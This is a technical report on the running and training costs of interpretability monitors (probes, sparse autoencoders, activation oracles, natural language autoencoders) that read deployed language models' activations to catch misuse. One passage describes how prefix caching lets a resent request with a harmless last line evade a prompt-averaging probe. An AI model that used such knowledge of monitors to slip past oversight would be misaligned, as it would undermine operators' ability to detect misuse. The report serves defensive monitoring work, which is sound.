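# The running cost of interpretability monitors on deployed language models

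## What a live monitor reads and where its cost falls

An interpretability monitor is a program that reads a language model's internal activations while the model serves users, and reports on some property of them. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it turns a user's text into a response. Developers want such monitors mainly to catch misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind built monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that led to their use in public versions of Gemini. A second language model could read every conversation instead, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A monitor that reads activations uses numbers that the served model has already computed,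 so in the best case the operator pays only for a small extra calculation. Some monitors come close to that best case and others fall far short, for reasons that depend on how a server produces an answer.

### How a server answers a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) popularised this way of describing the model. Most monitors read activations, each of which is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Llama 2-13B, a mid-sized open model, has 40 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces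 40,000 activations. Few monitors read them all, and Kramár and colleagues use only a single layer from the middle of the model.

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the server passes all the prompt's tokens through the layers in parallel and gets the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so each needs its own pass through every layer.

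Prefill is limited by arithmetic, and decode by memory. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch the model's weights from memory. During prefill, one fetch serves hundreds or thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is the bottleneck and the phase is called compute-bound. During decode, the same fetch serves only one token per request, and the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory. Servers reduce this waiting by decoding for many users at once, so that each fetch serves a whole batch. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All About Transformer Inference*, estimates that arithmetic takes as long as fetching the weights at about 240 tokens per pass on one Google chip, the TPU v5e. In decode, that means 240 users generating at the same moment, which few interactive services reach.

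When memory reads limit decoding speed, a little extra arithmetic adds almost no time, but extra weights must be read from memory at every step. A monitor with a few thousand weights hardly slows decoding, while one with a billion makes each step noticeably longer, much as extra layers in the model would. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, and the computation a monitor adds there grows with the length of the prompt.

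Batching also mixes tokens from different users. vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, joins the tokens of all current requests into one long sequence for each pass and lets requests enter and leave between passes, a method called continuous batching (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*). A monitor attached to the model therefore receives activations from many users in one block and must track which activations belong to which user.

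The remaining piece is the KV cache. Each layer contains an attention step, in which a token draws on information from the tokens before it. That information takes the form of two vectors per earlier token, a key and a value, and the server stores them in GPU memory so that it need not recompute them for every new token. The store grows with each token of each conversation. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens,

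where a head is one of the parallel units within the attention step. *Stream2LLM* (2026) works this out for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, a single request with 32,000 tokens of context takes about 4 GB. The model's own weights take about 16 GB at the same precision, so four long conversations need as much memory as the model.

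Everything else on the GPU takes up memory that this cache could use. When vLLM starts, it loads the model's weights, runs a trial pass to measure how much of its memory allowance remains, and gives the remainder to the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. If the blocks run out later, new requests wait, or the server evicts a running request and recomputes its cache afterwards. A monitor whose weights sit on the same GPU leaves less memory for the cache, as *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) notes for large sparse autoencoders. An 80 GB card running Llama-3.1-8B has room for roughly sixteen requests of 32,000 tokens, ignoring working memory, and every 4 GB the monitor occupies reduces that number by one.

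Activations take up little memory because the server can reuse the space once the next layer has run. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens in Llama 2-13B, How To Scale Your Model puts one layer's activations at about 80 MB, compared with 6.7 GB for the KV cache. A monitor must either read each activation as it is produced or store it, and storing all 40 layers for the whole sequence would take extra memory equal to about half the KV cache.

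In a conversation of several turns, the server reuses the cached keys and values and processes only the newly added tokens, as *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes. Earlier turns therefore produce no new activations. This saves money because the monitor reads each token once instead of once per turn, but a monitor that judges the whole conversation has to keep its own running record across turns.

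### How to measure the cost

A monitor's overhead is the latency, computation or memory it adds to a server. Two of the usual measures concern delays that a single user notices. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and seeing the answer begin, including prefill and any time in a queue. Time per output token is the wait between successive tokens after that. *TaxBreak* (2026) names these two as the main latency measures of production systems. Gordic instead calls each wait between tokens the inter-token latency and uses "time per output token" for the average over an answer.

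Averages and medians can hide long pauses. Suppose an answer has a hundred waits between tokens, 98 of 20 milliseconds and two of one second. The average is about 40 milliseconds and the median is 20. Either figure would look healthy, although the user saw the text freeze twice. The 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the waits do not exceed, is one second. In *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025) found that influential papers on serving often gave only a median or only a tail figure, and they ask for the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles together. This advice matters for monitors because a monitor that does heavy work on a few requests can delay them without changing the median.

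Throughput, the number of tokens or requests that given hardware serves per second, is the measure closest to what the operator pays for. Larger batches raise throughput, but they also raise latency. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a model with 30 billion parameters, spread over 16 chips with long contexts, needs at least 2.5 milliseconds for a decode step with 4 requests and about 21 milliseconds with 256. The larger batch produces 64 times as many tokens per step, but each user waits about eight times as long for each token. An operator can therefore hide a monitor's effect on one measure by letting the other get worse, so a throughput figure means little without the matching latency.

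KV-cache capacity is the number of tokens whose keys and values fit in the remaining memory. Losing capacity may have no visible effect on a quiet server, but under load, fewer requests fit in a batch and throughput falls.

Which of these measures a monitor worsens depends partly on the traffic. In a public 2024 trace of coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, tabulated by Agrawal and colleagues, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median answer had 8; for conversations, the medians were 928 and 41. A monitor that read every token of such traffic would do nearly all its work in prefill, and users would notice it, if at all, as a slower start to the answer. These traces are now old, and models that write out long reasoning before they answer spend far more of their time in decode, so overhead per generated token matters more on services that run them.

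### Three kinds of reader

Suppose a user asks for a script that finds unpatched machines on a company's network and copies itself onto each one. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary defensive security work. Three kinds of monitor would each produce a different sort of output for this request.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a token's activation by a learned weight and adds up the products, which gives one number per token. In the simplest version, it then averages these numbers over the prompt, adds a constant and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting score is σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·x_j), where x_j is the activation at token j of n, w is the vector of weights, b is the constant and σ is the squeezing function. For the request above, the score might be 0.94. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.8,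 the server can refuse the request or send it on for a closer look. The probe gives no reason for its score, and detecting a second property, such as help with biological weapons, requires a second set of weights.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) outputs a list of active features. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a large matrix and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the few that remain (*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, 2025). Many of these features match concepts a person can name. The SAEs in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) have 16,384 features, with roughly ten to twenty active at once. For the example request, the list might include "network scanning", "malware" and "shell scripts", each with a strength. A model usually writes these labels afterwards from texts that activate the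 feature, and Spanioli and David warn that the labels are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong. To reach a verdict, a monitor also needs a rule or a small classifier on top of the list. It does not need the decoder, and it may not need the whole encoder, because each feature has its own row of weights, the encoder row, which can run without the others.

A decoder-based reader is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and write about them. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) receive activations and a question, such as whether the user wants help with a cyberattack, and answer in words. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) needs no question. One model writes a few short paragraphs about an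 activation, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. For the example request, an NLA might write that the user wants self-spreading code and presents the job as an authorised security test. This text conveys far more than a score, and nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for, but it may be partly false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs invent details, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the faults of current oracles.

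### Paying once and paying for every token

Most of what researchers know about these readers comes from studies that read a chosen set of activations once, so even a very large study ends. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the interpretability company's engineers collected activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, to train an SAE. The job takes about six hours on ten servers of eight GPUs each. The engineers chose the text in advance, so they could run everything as prefill and skip decode, and no user was waiting for an answer.

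A live monitor has none of these freedoms. It has to process requests when users send them and answers as the model generates them, one token at a time. A service that handles 3 billion tokens a day has another 3 billion to monitor the next day. However, Goodfire had to pay to run Kimi K2 itself, whereas the operator of a live service runs the model anyway and pays only the added cost of the monitor. Live monitoring can therefore be cheaper per token, but the cost continues for as long as the monitor runs.

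Training has to be repeated for each new model, since a monitor trained on one model's activations may not suit the next. Minor revisions may not need retraining, as Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to fine-tuned variants of a model without training the oracles again. A monitor that takes little compute to train can still take a lot to run. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in ten GPU-hours, but every question put to that oracle requires running a language model. NLAs take a lot of compute both to train and to run. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the trained NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads. A researcher studying forty activations can ignore the compute this takes, but it is the deciding factor for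 an operator who wants to read every token, because the monitor would generate hundreds of tokens for each one the service handled.

The operator can cut the running cost by making each reading cheaper or by reading less. Reading less lowers the monitor's coverage, which is the share of requests, tokens, layers and concepts it examines. The monitor will miss an attack in the part it doesn't examine, however good the reader is.

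## Estimating the training bill and the running bill

An operator can estimate how much compute a monitor will need before building it, because most of the compute goes to multiplying activations by matrices of known size. The usual unit is the multiply-accumulate, which is one multiplication whose result the chip adds to a running total. Multiplying a matrix by one vector uses each weight once, so it takes one multiply-accumulate per weight. A forward pass, which runs one token through all the layers of a language model, therefore needs about one multiply-accumulate per model parameter. This estimate leaves out attention to earlier tokens, so the actual number is somewhat higher in long conversations.

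### Counting operations

If an activation has d entries, the three kinds of reader need these multiply-accumulates:

- a linear probe: d for each activation it reads
- an SAE encoder: features × d for each token, multiplied by the number of layers it covers
- a decoder-based reader: the reader's parameters × the tokens it writes, for each activation it reads

Memory is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight, usually two. The decoder-based reader's memory depends only on its parameter count, because it uses the same weights for every token it writes.

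Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, is a good example because researchers have published many SAEs for it. It has about 9.2 billion parameters, 42 layers and activations of 3,584 entries. The figures below are this report's estimates from those dimensions. Spanioli and David also arrive at 59 million for a one-layer encoder.

| Monitor | Multiply-accumulates per token read | Relative to one forward pass | Weights |
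|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 3,584 | 0.00004% | 7 KB |
| SAE encoder, 16,384 features, one layer | 59 million | 0.6% | 117 MB |
| The same encoder size on all 42 layers | 2.5 billion | 27% | 4.9 GB |
| SAE encoder, 1,048,576 features, one layer | 3.8 billion | 41% | 7.5 GB |
| Reader as large as the model, writing 500 tokens | 4.6 trillion | 500 times | 18.4 GB |

A thousand probes on one layer add only 0.04% to the model's arithmetic, so the number of probes hardly matters. An encoder row takes as much compute as a probe, so running a 16,384-feature encoder takes as much as running 16,384 probes, but an operator who needs only four features can compute just those four rows. Spanioli and David's monitors use 3.8 features on average, which takes about 14,000 multiply-accumulates per token.

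Running whole encoders takes a lot of compute when the operator wants many features from many layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) includes million-feature SAEs for three layers of Gemma-2-9B. Running all three encoders on every token would more than double the arithmetic needed to serve the model.

The compute a decoder-based reader needs depends on its own size, which need not match that of the model it reads. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter reader for a 12-billion-parameter model, so each token it writes takes a third of the compute of the larger model's forward pass. It explains activations slightly less well than a 12-billion-parameter reader, with a validation loss of 1.66 against 1.60. The length of the explanation affects compute just as much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let their NLAs write about 500 tokens per activation,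 whereas Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, capped theirs at 150. In theory, using a reader a third of the model's size and limiting it to 150 tokens would reduce the compute per activation from 500 of the model's forward passes to 50, which is still 50 times the compute needed to serve the token.

### Counting bytes

Prefill speed depends mainly on the number of operations, but in decode with few users the server spends most of its time reading weights from memory. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs at least 5.5 milliseconds per step to read Gemma-2-9B's 18.4 GB of weights, whether it is generating for one user or fifty. Encoders on all 42 layers add 4.9 GB to each step, or about 1.5 milliseconds. Lieberum and colleagues ran into the same limit while training wide SAEs, and note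 that larger batches ease it.

A probe adds 7 KB, which the GPU reads in about two nanoseconds. Starting any new operation on a GPU takes several microseconds, a thousand times longer. For the smallest monitors, the formulas therefore give only a lower bound on the delay, and the actual delay depends on how the software adds the extra operation.

In the table, an encoder's share of the bytes equals its share of the operations, because the model and the encoder both store two bytes per weight and use each weight once per token. The two shares differ when the operator compresses only the model. At four bits per weight, Gemma-2-9B shrinks to 4.6 GB, while 42 encoders left at sixteen bits still take 4.9 GB. The encoders still add 27% to the number of multiply-accumulates, but they more than double the bytes of weights that the GPU must read at each step. An estimate based on operations alone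 would leave out this extra reading. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the operator should divide the monitor's operations by the parameters in use, not by the total.

A decoder-based reader generates its explanation one token at a time, so it has a decode phase of its own. If it handled one activation at a time, it would read its 18.4 GB of weights 500 times and take nearly three seconds on an H100. If it explained 200 activations in one batch, the same memory reads would serve all 200. It is easy to collect a batch that large from stored activations, but hard while a user is waiting for the verdict.

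Spanioli and David report that a monitor built on a full 16,384-feature encoder takes 115,261 KiB of memory, within 1% of the size the formulas give. They report 112.6 KiB for a logistic-regression probe, sixteen times the calculated 7 KiB. One guess is that the probe was stored with its normalisation statistics in double precision, which would fit the larger figure. The difference is trivial for one probe, but a thousand probes of the reported size would take about as much memory as the whole encoder.

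### What training costs

Researchers usually report training compute in GPU-hours and sometimes as total floating-point operations. To compare the two in the estimates below, we assume that one GPU performs 4×10^14 useful floating-point operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak. We count each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

Linear probes cost almost nothing to train once the labelled examples exist. Most of Spanioli and David's tasks use 1,024 examples for training and validation together. If each were 1,000 tokens long, a GPU would need less than a minute to compute the activations for Gemma-2-9B, and a CPU could then fit the probe's weights. The main expense is finding or writing the labelled examples.

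Activation oracles cost more to train, but still little. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten GPU-hours on H100s, and their oracle for Llama-3.3-70B took 90 on the slightly newer H200. They kept the cost down by training small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, instead of all the model's weights. The training set had about a million examples and 65 million tokens. By the usual rule of six floating-point operations per parameter per training token, the two runs should have taken about 2 and 19 GPU-hours at the assumed rate. Both took nearly five times as long, which suggests the rate is too high for research code.

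NLAs cost much more to train. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 1.5 days on two servers of eight H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. This raised the share of activation variance captured by the reconstruction from 0.38 to 0.71. The 576 hours exclude the warm start, an earlier stage in which the reader and the reconstructor learn from summaries written by a stronger model. Bazzani and Mossing's warm start for an 8-billion-parameter model used five positions in each of 100,000 documents, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write about half a million short texts. An operator without free access to such a model would also have to pay for those tokens.

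*Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder's model card for an independently trained reader, gives a second figure for a model of this size, about 440 seconds per training step on six B200 GPUs. At that rate, 600 steps take 440 GPU-hours on a faster chip than the H100. The card is inconsistent about batch size and number of steps, so this estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

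Most of the improvement comes early in these runs. In ceselder's run, the variance explained rose from 53% to 72.6% in the first 100 steps and reached only 77.5% by step 590. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain takes several times more training. When Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations helped with auditing tasks, every score rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 iterations, and some then fell. An operator who stopped at iteration 100 would cut the cost of reinforcement learning by about 80% and might lose little.

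The training bill for SAEs depends on how many the operator wants. The Gemma Scope release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in how many features are active at once. Lieberum and colleagues report that training them took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, while Google DeepMind (2024) gives the figure as about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. These estimates agree. Assuming 3.1×10^23 operations for GPT-3 and 8 trillion training tokens for Gemma 2 9B, both come to between 6 and 7×10^22 operations. At the assumed rate, that is roughly 45,000 GPU-hours, nearly eighty times the NLA run. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which presents a newer set of SAEs for models of up to 27 billion parameters, still calls such suites costly compared with probes.

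A monitor rarely needs a whole suite of SAEs, and a single SAE takes far less compute to train. Lieberum and colleagues process a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,072-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design. At that speed, processing the 8 billion tokens they used for most SAEs takes about a day, or 195 chip-hours. Academic groups use less compute. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports about 60 hours on two A800 GPUs to train 30 SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, or four GPU-hours each, with about 500 million tokens per SAE.

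These hours may exclude the time needed to produce the activations. Lieberum and colleagues ran the model beforehand and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again. This saves money when many SAEs share the same activations, but an operator who trains one SAE pays the full cost of running the model.

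Retraining for each new version of a model multiplies these costs. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new reader for every fine-tuned copy of a model would cost more than the audit it was meant for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, but did not study this carefully. For SAEs, McDougall and colleagues fine-tune the base model's SAEs on conversations from the chat version instead of training new ones.

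### When running overtakes training

The break-even point is the number of activations at which the total running cost equals the training cost. To find it, divide the training cost by the cost of reading one activation. For the Gemma-3-27B reader, this text's own estimate goes as follows:

- Training: 576 GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4×10^14 operations per second ≈ 8.3×10^20 operations.
- Reading one activation: 2 × 27 billion parameters × 500 tokens = 2.7×10^13 operations, or about 0.07 GPU-seconds.
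- Break-even: 8.3×10^20 ÷ 2.7×10^13 ≈ 31 million activations.

If a service handled 3 billion tokens a day and had the NLA explain every one, the explanations would take more compute than the NLA's reinforcement learning after a quarter of an hour. The monitor would need about 2,300 GPUs, while the model itself would need fewer than five at the same ideal rate. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the reinforcement learning costs about $1,700 in total and the monitor about $170,000 a day.

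Sampling tokens lets the same number of activations cover more transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen tokens per transcript to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. At that rate, 31 million activations cover about 600,000 transcripts, which is more than most audits need but could be a few hours of traffic for a large service.

The estimate omits the warm start, which would raise the training bill and move the break-even point later. It also leaves out two parts of the running bill: processing the reader's prompt, and having a program or person read the 500-token explanation. It assumes large batches as well. A reader that ran at only a quarter of the assumed speed would break even at about 8 million activations, while one that wrote 150 tokens at full speed would need about 100 million.

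Bazzani and Mossing's settings allow a check that does not depend on GPU speed. Their reader generated 256 × 8 explanations in each of 500 iterations, or about a million. For each explanation, training also involved comparing the reader with its starting version, updating it, and running and updating the reconstructor. If a training update counts as three forward passes, each explanation takes about seven times as much compute in training as in use. The finished reader would therefore use as much compute as its reinforcement learning did after explaining about 7 million activations. The two estimates differ by a factor of four, which is reasonable for different models and training lengths, and both are a tiny fraction of a large service's daily traffic.

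An activation oracle's running bill equals its training bill at a similar point. If a question and its answer total 65 tokens, the average length of Karvonen and colleagues' training examples, the 8-billion-parameter oracle takes about 14 million questions to match its ten hours of training. An operator who asks one question for each of ten concepts per activation reaches that number after 1.4 million activations.

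An SAE's running cost takes far longer to overtake its training cost. Training uses both the encoder and the decoder, and calculating the updates roughly triples the work. In service, only the encoder runs, so each training token takes about six times as much compute as a token in service. An SAE of any width must therefore process about six times as many tokens as it was trained on before running it has used more compute than training it. For an SAE trained on 8 billion tokens, that is 48 billion tokens, or 16 days at 3 billion a day. Producing the activations for just one 131,072-feature SAE on Gemma-2-9B would take about three times as much compute as training it, and would extend the 16 days to about two months.

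For a linear probe, the same calculation gives 2.6 trillion tokens, or more than two years of that traffic. Even then, the training and running bills are so small that an operator choosing between probes can ignore them and spend the money on better training examples.

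## Taking activations out of the server and measuring the slowdown

Scoring an activation with a linear probe takes almost no compute, but obtaining the activation can add far more overhead. The server reuses the memory that holds an activation once the next layer has run. Much of the server's speed also comes from optimisations that restrict what extra code can run during a forward pass.

### Hooks and CUDA graphs

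Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a function that runs each time a chosen layer finishes and can copy or score the layer's output. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, timed the copying step on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Copying one layer's activations added no measurable delay at a batch size of one and a 0.067% delay at a batch size of eight. The copy took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. A forward pass at batch size one took about 26 milliseconds, so if the larger batch took about as long, the copy added less than 20 microseconds. These figures don't include running the probe.

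On a production server, a hook can make decoding several times slower because it prevents the server from using CUDA graphs. Without a graph, the CPU separately launches each of the many small GPU operations in a forward pass. During decoding, an operation often finishes before the CPU has launched the next one, so the GPU sits idle. With a CUDA graph, the server records the whole sequence once at start-up and then replays it with little work by the CPU.

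*Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) explains that a graph can be replayed only if its operations, tensor shapes and memory addresses stay fixed. Only the numbers may change. Servers therefore record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad each batch up to the nearest recorded size. *RoCoKV* (2026) adds that no operation in the graph may force the CPU and GPU to wait for each other, which rules out copying an activation to the CPU and waiting for it to arrive.

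An ordinary hook is Python code that runs on the CPU, so a CUDA graph does not record it. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), a plug-in for reading activations in vLLM, such hooks run only in eager mode, where the CPU launches every operation itself. An operator who installs a hook on even one layer therefore loses CUDA graphs for the whole model.

In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured the slowdown on Llama-3.1-8B. NNsight and TransformerLens, two research libraries that run in eager mode, raised the mean wait between tokens by 154% to 494% over plain vLLM. These libraries also differ from vLLM in other ways, but EasySteer, which is built on vLLM, raised the wait by a similar 148% to 510% in eager mode. Their system, OrigaMI, instead compiles the monitor's operations into the CUDA graph. On the same tasks as NNsight and TransformerLens, its overhead was between 0.5% and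 5.6% on each of four measures of latency and throughput.

Gao's result is compatible with these findings. Gao compared passes with and without the copy, and if neither used a CUDA graph, the comparison would leave out the slowdown from losing the graph. Copying takes little time, and an operator can keep it that way by recording the copy in the graph. Splitting the graph around a hook is a poor compromise. When EasySteer did this, the time to first token rose by up to 59% and the mean wait between tokens by up to 68%.

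Building the monitor into the graph makes it harder to change. Normally the operator has to restart the server to add or remove a monitor, which Blum and colleagues timed at 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and 60 seconds for larger ones such as Qwen3-32B. Recording the graphs takes about 70% of that time. The restart also discards the KV cache of every request in progress. OrigaMI avoids the restart by recording all the monitors in advance and disabling the unwanted ones between passes, which takes microseconds. In their tests, disabled monitors caused no measurable slowdown.

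Some quantities, such as attention scores, are hard to read even inside the graph. These scores measure how much each token draws on each earlier one, and they never reach the GPU's main memory because the fast attention routines compute and discard them in small blocks. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified routine that exports only the scores above a threshold, a workaround the residual stream doesn't need. With 16,000-token prompts, the routine raised the mean wait between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the scores a second time.

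### Buffering and streaming

A monitor that reads several layers can collect its activations in two ways. With buffering, the server copies each layer's residual stream into reserved memory and scores everything after the last layer. With streaming, it scores each layer as it runs and keeps only the result. For a linear probe the two give the same answer, apart from rounding, because the score is a sum over layers:

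s = b + Σ w_ℓ·x_ℓ,

where x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and w_ℓ is the probe's weights for that layer. The server can add each term to a running total and discard the activation.

Spanioli and David compared the two methods in vLLM on one A100 GPU, using Gemma-2-9B and keeping CUDA graphs in both. Buffering the residual streams of all 42 layers reduced throughput by 7.2% and KV-cache capacity by 6.2% before any probe ran. They then added 1,000 linear probes, each reading every layer. The table gives throughput and capacity as percentages of plain vLLM's, and its last column shows the rise in 99th-percentile time per output token at 8 requests per second.

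| Design | Throughput | KV capacity | Slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffered, last token | 92.3% | 94.8% | +4.5% |
| Streamed, last token | 95.2% | 99.4% | +10.3% |
| Buffered, averaged over the prompt | 85.1% | 76.5% | not run |
| Streamed, averaged over the prompt | 95.8% | 99.3% | +8.4% |

The memory loss is about what the activations' dimensions predict. The server processed up to 8,192 tokens per pass, so the buffer needs 42 layers × 8,192 tokens × 3,584 entries × 2 bytes, or 2.5 GB. An 80 GB card has roughly 50 GB left for the cache after the weights and a safety margin, so the buffer should take about 5% of that space. vLLM's trial pass at start-up uses the largest size, so the operator loses this memory permanently, even if most passes are small.

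Averaging over the prompt makes buffering worse, because the server must also keep data for each request from one pass to the next. The buffered design kept an average activation for each of the 42 layers, which took 588 KiB per request at four bytes per number. The streamed design kept a running score for each of the 1,000 probes, which took 3.9 KiB per request.

Streaming had worse tail latency, however, probably because it adds a small calculation to every layer of every decode step, whereas buffering does all the scoring in one larger operation at the end. Spanioli and David give no error range for these latencies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For probes that read only layer 20, buffering and streaming hardly differed, and both kept about 98% of throughput and 99.9% of cache capacity. An operator who reads one or two layers can choose whichever is easier to build. Streaming is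 the better choice for reading many layers, provided the operator checks the slowest responses as well as the throughput.

### Keeping users and prompts apart

Continuous batching mixes users' requests within each pass, so Spanioli and David keep each request's running totals in a slot numbered by vLLM's scheduler. OrigaMI uses a table with one bit for each pair of request and monitor, so a monitor can process one user's tokens and skip another's. The server rewrites the table before each pass but keeps it at the same memory address, so the CUDA graph remains valid.

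To keep a long prompt from delaying other requests, servers often split it into pieces and process them in successive passes, which is called chunked prefill. A monitor that buffers activations and averages them at the end of each pass would then score only the latest piece. To score the whole prompt, it must carry a running sum and a token count from pass to pass and divide only after the last piece. A monitor that streams activations already keeps the running sum.

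### Moving activations off the GPU

A monitor's result is small enough to move easily. OrigaMI copies a few bytes per request to the CPU between passes, when the server already exchanges data with the CPU for scheduling. Activations are much larger. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 MB of activations for a text of about 8,000 tokens. An operator might still want to move them, for example to run a decoder-based reader on another machine or to save them for a later investigation.

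Goodfire's engineers built such a pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking by modifying SGLang, another open-source server. The only extra work in the forward pass is copying the activation into a preallocated staging area on the GPU. A separate CPU thread waits for that copy to finish, then moves the data into CPU memory that the GPU can write to directly. Another thread separates the data by document, labels each piece of a long prompt with its position so that later programs can rejoin them, compresses the result and writes it to disk. Because each stage runs at its own pace, a slow disk does not immediately delay the model.

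Kimi K2 runs on eight GPUs, each of which computes part of every layer. The engineers read the residual stream just after the GPUs combine their partial results, so they did not have to assemble each activation themselves. They did not use CUDA graphs because these help mainly in decode, and their research job used only prefill.

A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second in this way. At that speed, ten servers finished the job in six hours, and Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The transfer can therefore be fast, but Goodfire does not report the servers' speed without extraction, so its result does not show how much extraction would slow a live service. Storage would also be a problem, because the 3 billion activations took up about 33 TB after compression, and a service of that size would produce as much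 every day from a single layer.

vLLM has had its own extraction feature since version 0.18.0. It stores the activations in the same kind of memory blocks as the KV cache, and a connector then copies them elsewhere. Schmitt-Ulms notes that it saves activations only for the prompt, not for the answer, and that the first version of the connector holds up the server while it writes to disk. In that form the feature suits the collection of training data better than live monitoring. DMI, a plug-in for vLLM, captures activations on the GPU, holds them in CPU memory and streams them to a database.

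### Tokens served from a cache

A server can also reuse the KV cache between users. vLLM does this by computing a short fingerprint of each 16-token block of a new prompt and looking for a match among its stored blocks (*PrefixBench-H100*, 2026). If the opening of the prompt matches, the server skips prefill for that part. As with the earlier turns of a conversation, the server does not recompute the residual streams for those tokens, so they yield no fresh activations (*Prefix Probing*, 2025).

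A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt still works when the server reuses cached keys and values. The server must process at least that token to predict the next one, and the token's activation draws on all the earlier tokens through the cache. A probe that averages over the prompt is less reliable. If a user resends a refused request with a new, harmless last line, the server may process only that line, and the probe would then average over it alone. The same prompt could get a high score on one server and a low score on another, depending on what each had cached.

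Turning off prefix caching solves the problem, but the server has to process every repeated opening again, which could easily take more compute than the monitor. The server can instead store the activations with the cached blocks, as vLLM's extraction feature does. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, so its cache takes 147 KB per token. Keeping activations from one layer would add 8 KB, or about 6%, and four layers would add 22%.

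Storing each probe's running sum at the end of each block would take much less memory. For 1,000 probes, the sums would take 4 KB per block, less than 0.2% of the block's size. Each sum depends only on the text up to that point, so it is valid for any later request that begins with the same text. The operator would have to discard the stored sums whenever the probes changed.

Spanioli and David turned prefix caching off for their throughput tests, so the figures in the table come from a server that processed every prompt in full. With caching on, a server does less prefill work when most prompts share a long opening, and the monitor's share of the total work could be larger or smaller than in their tests.

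### Measuring the slowdown

The basic measurement compares two runs of the same server, one with the monitor and one without. The model, software version, hardware and settings should be identical. CUDA graphs, chunked prefill and prefix caching should be on in both runs if the real service uses them. A third run, in which the server captures activations but does not score them, shows how much of the slowdown comes from extraction. Spanioli and David's figures for buffering alone come from a run of this kind.

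Both runs should do the same amount of work. Blum and colleagues ensure this by fixing each prompt at 512 tokens and each answer at 128. An operator should also test prompt and answer lengths typical of its own traffic. If that traffic resembles the Azure coding requests described earlier, its answers are very short, and a test with 128-token answers would give far too much weight to decode.

The timing of requests also affects the results. Blum and colleagues send all their requests with no rate limit, which keeps the server full and measures its maximum throughput. The time to first token is then mostly queueing, so it is a poor guide to delays under normal traffic. Spanioli and David add a test in which requests arrive at random times, at average rates from 2 to 32 per second.

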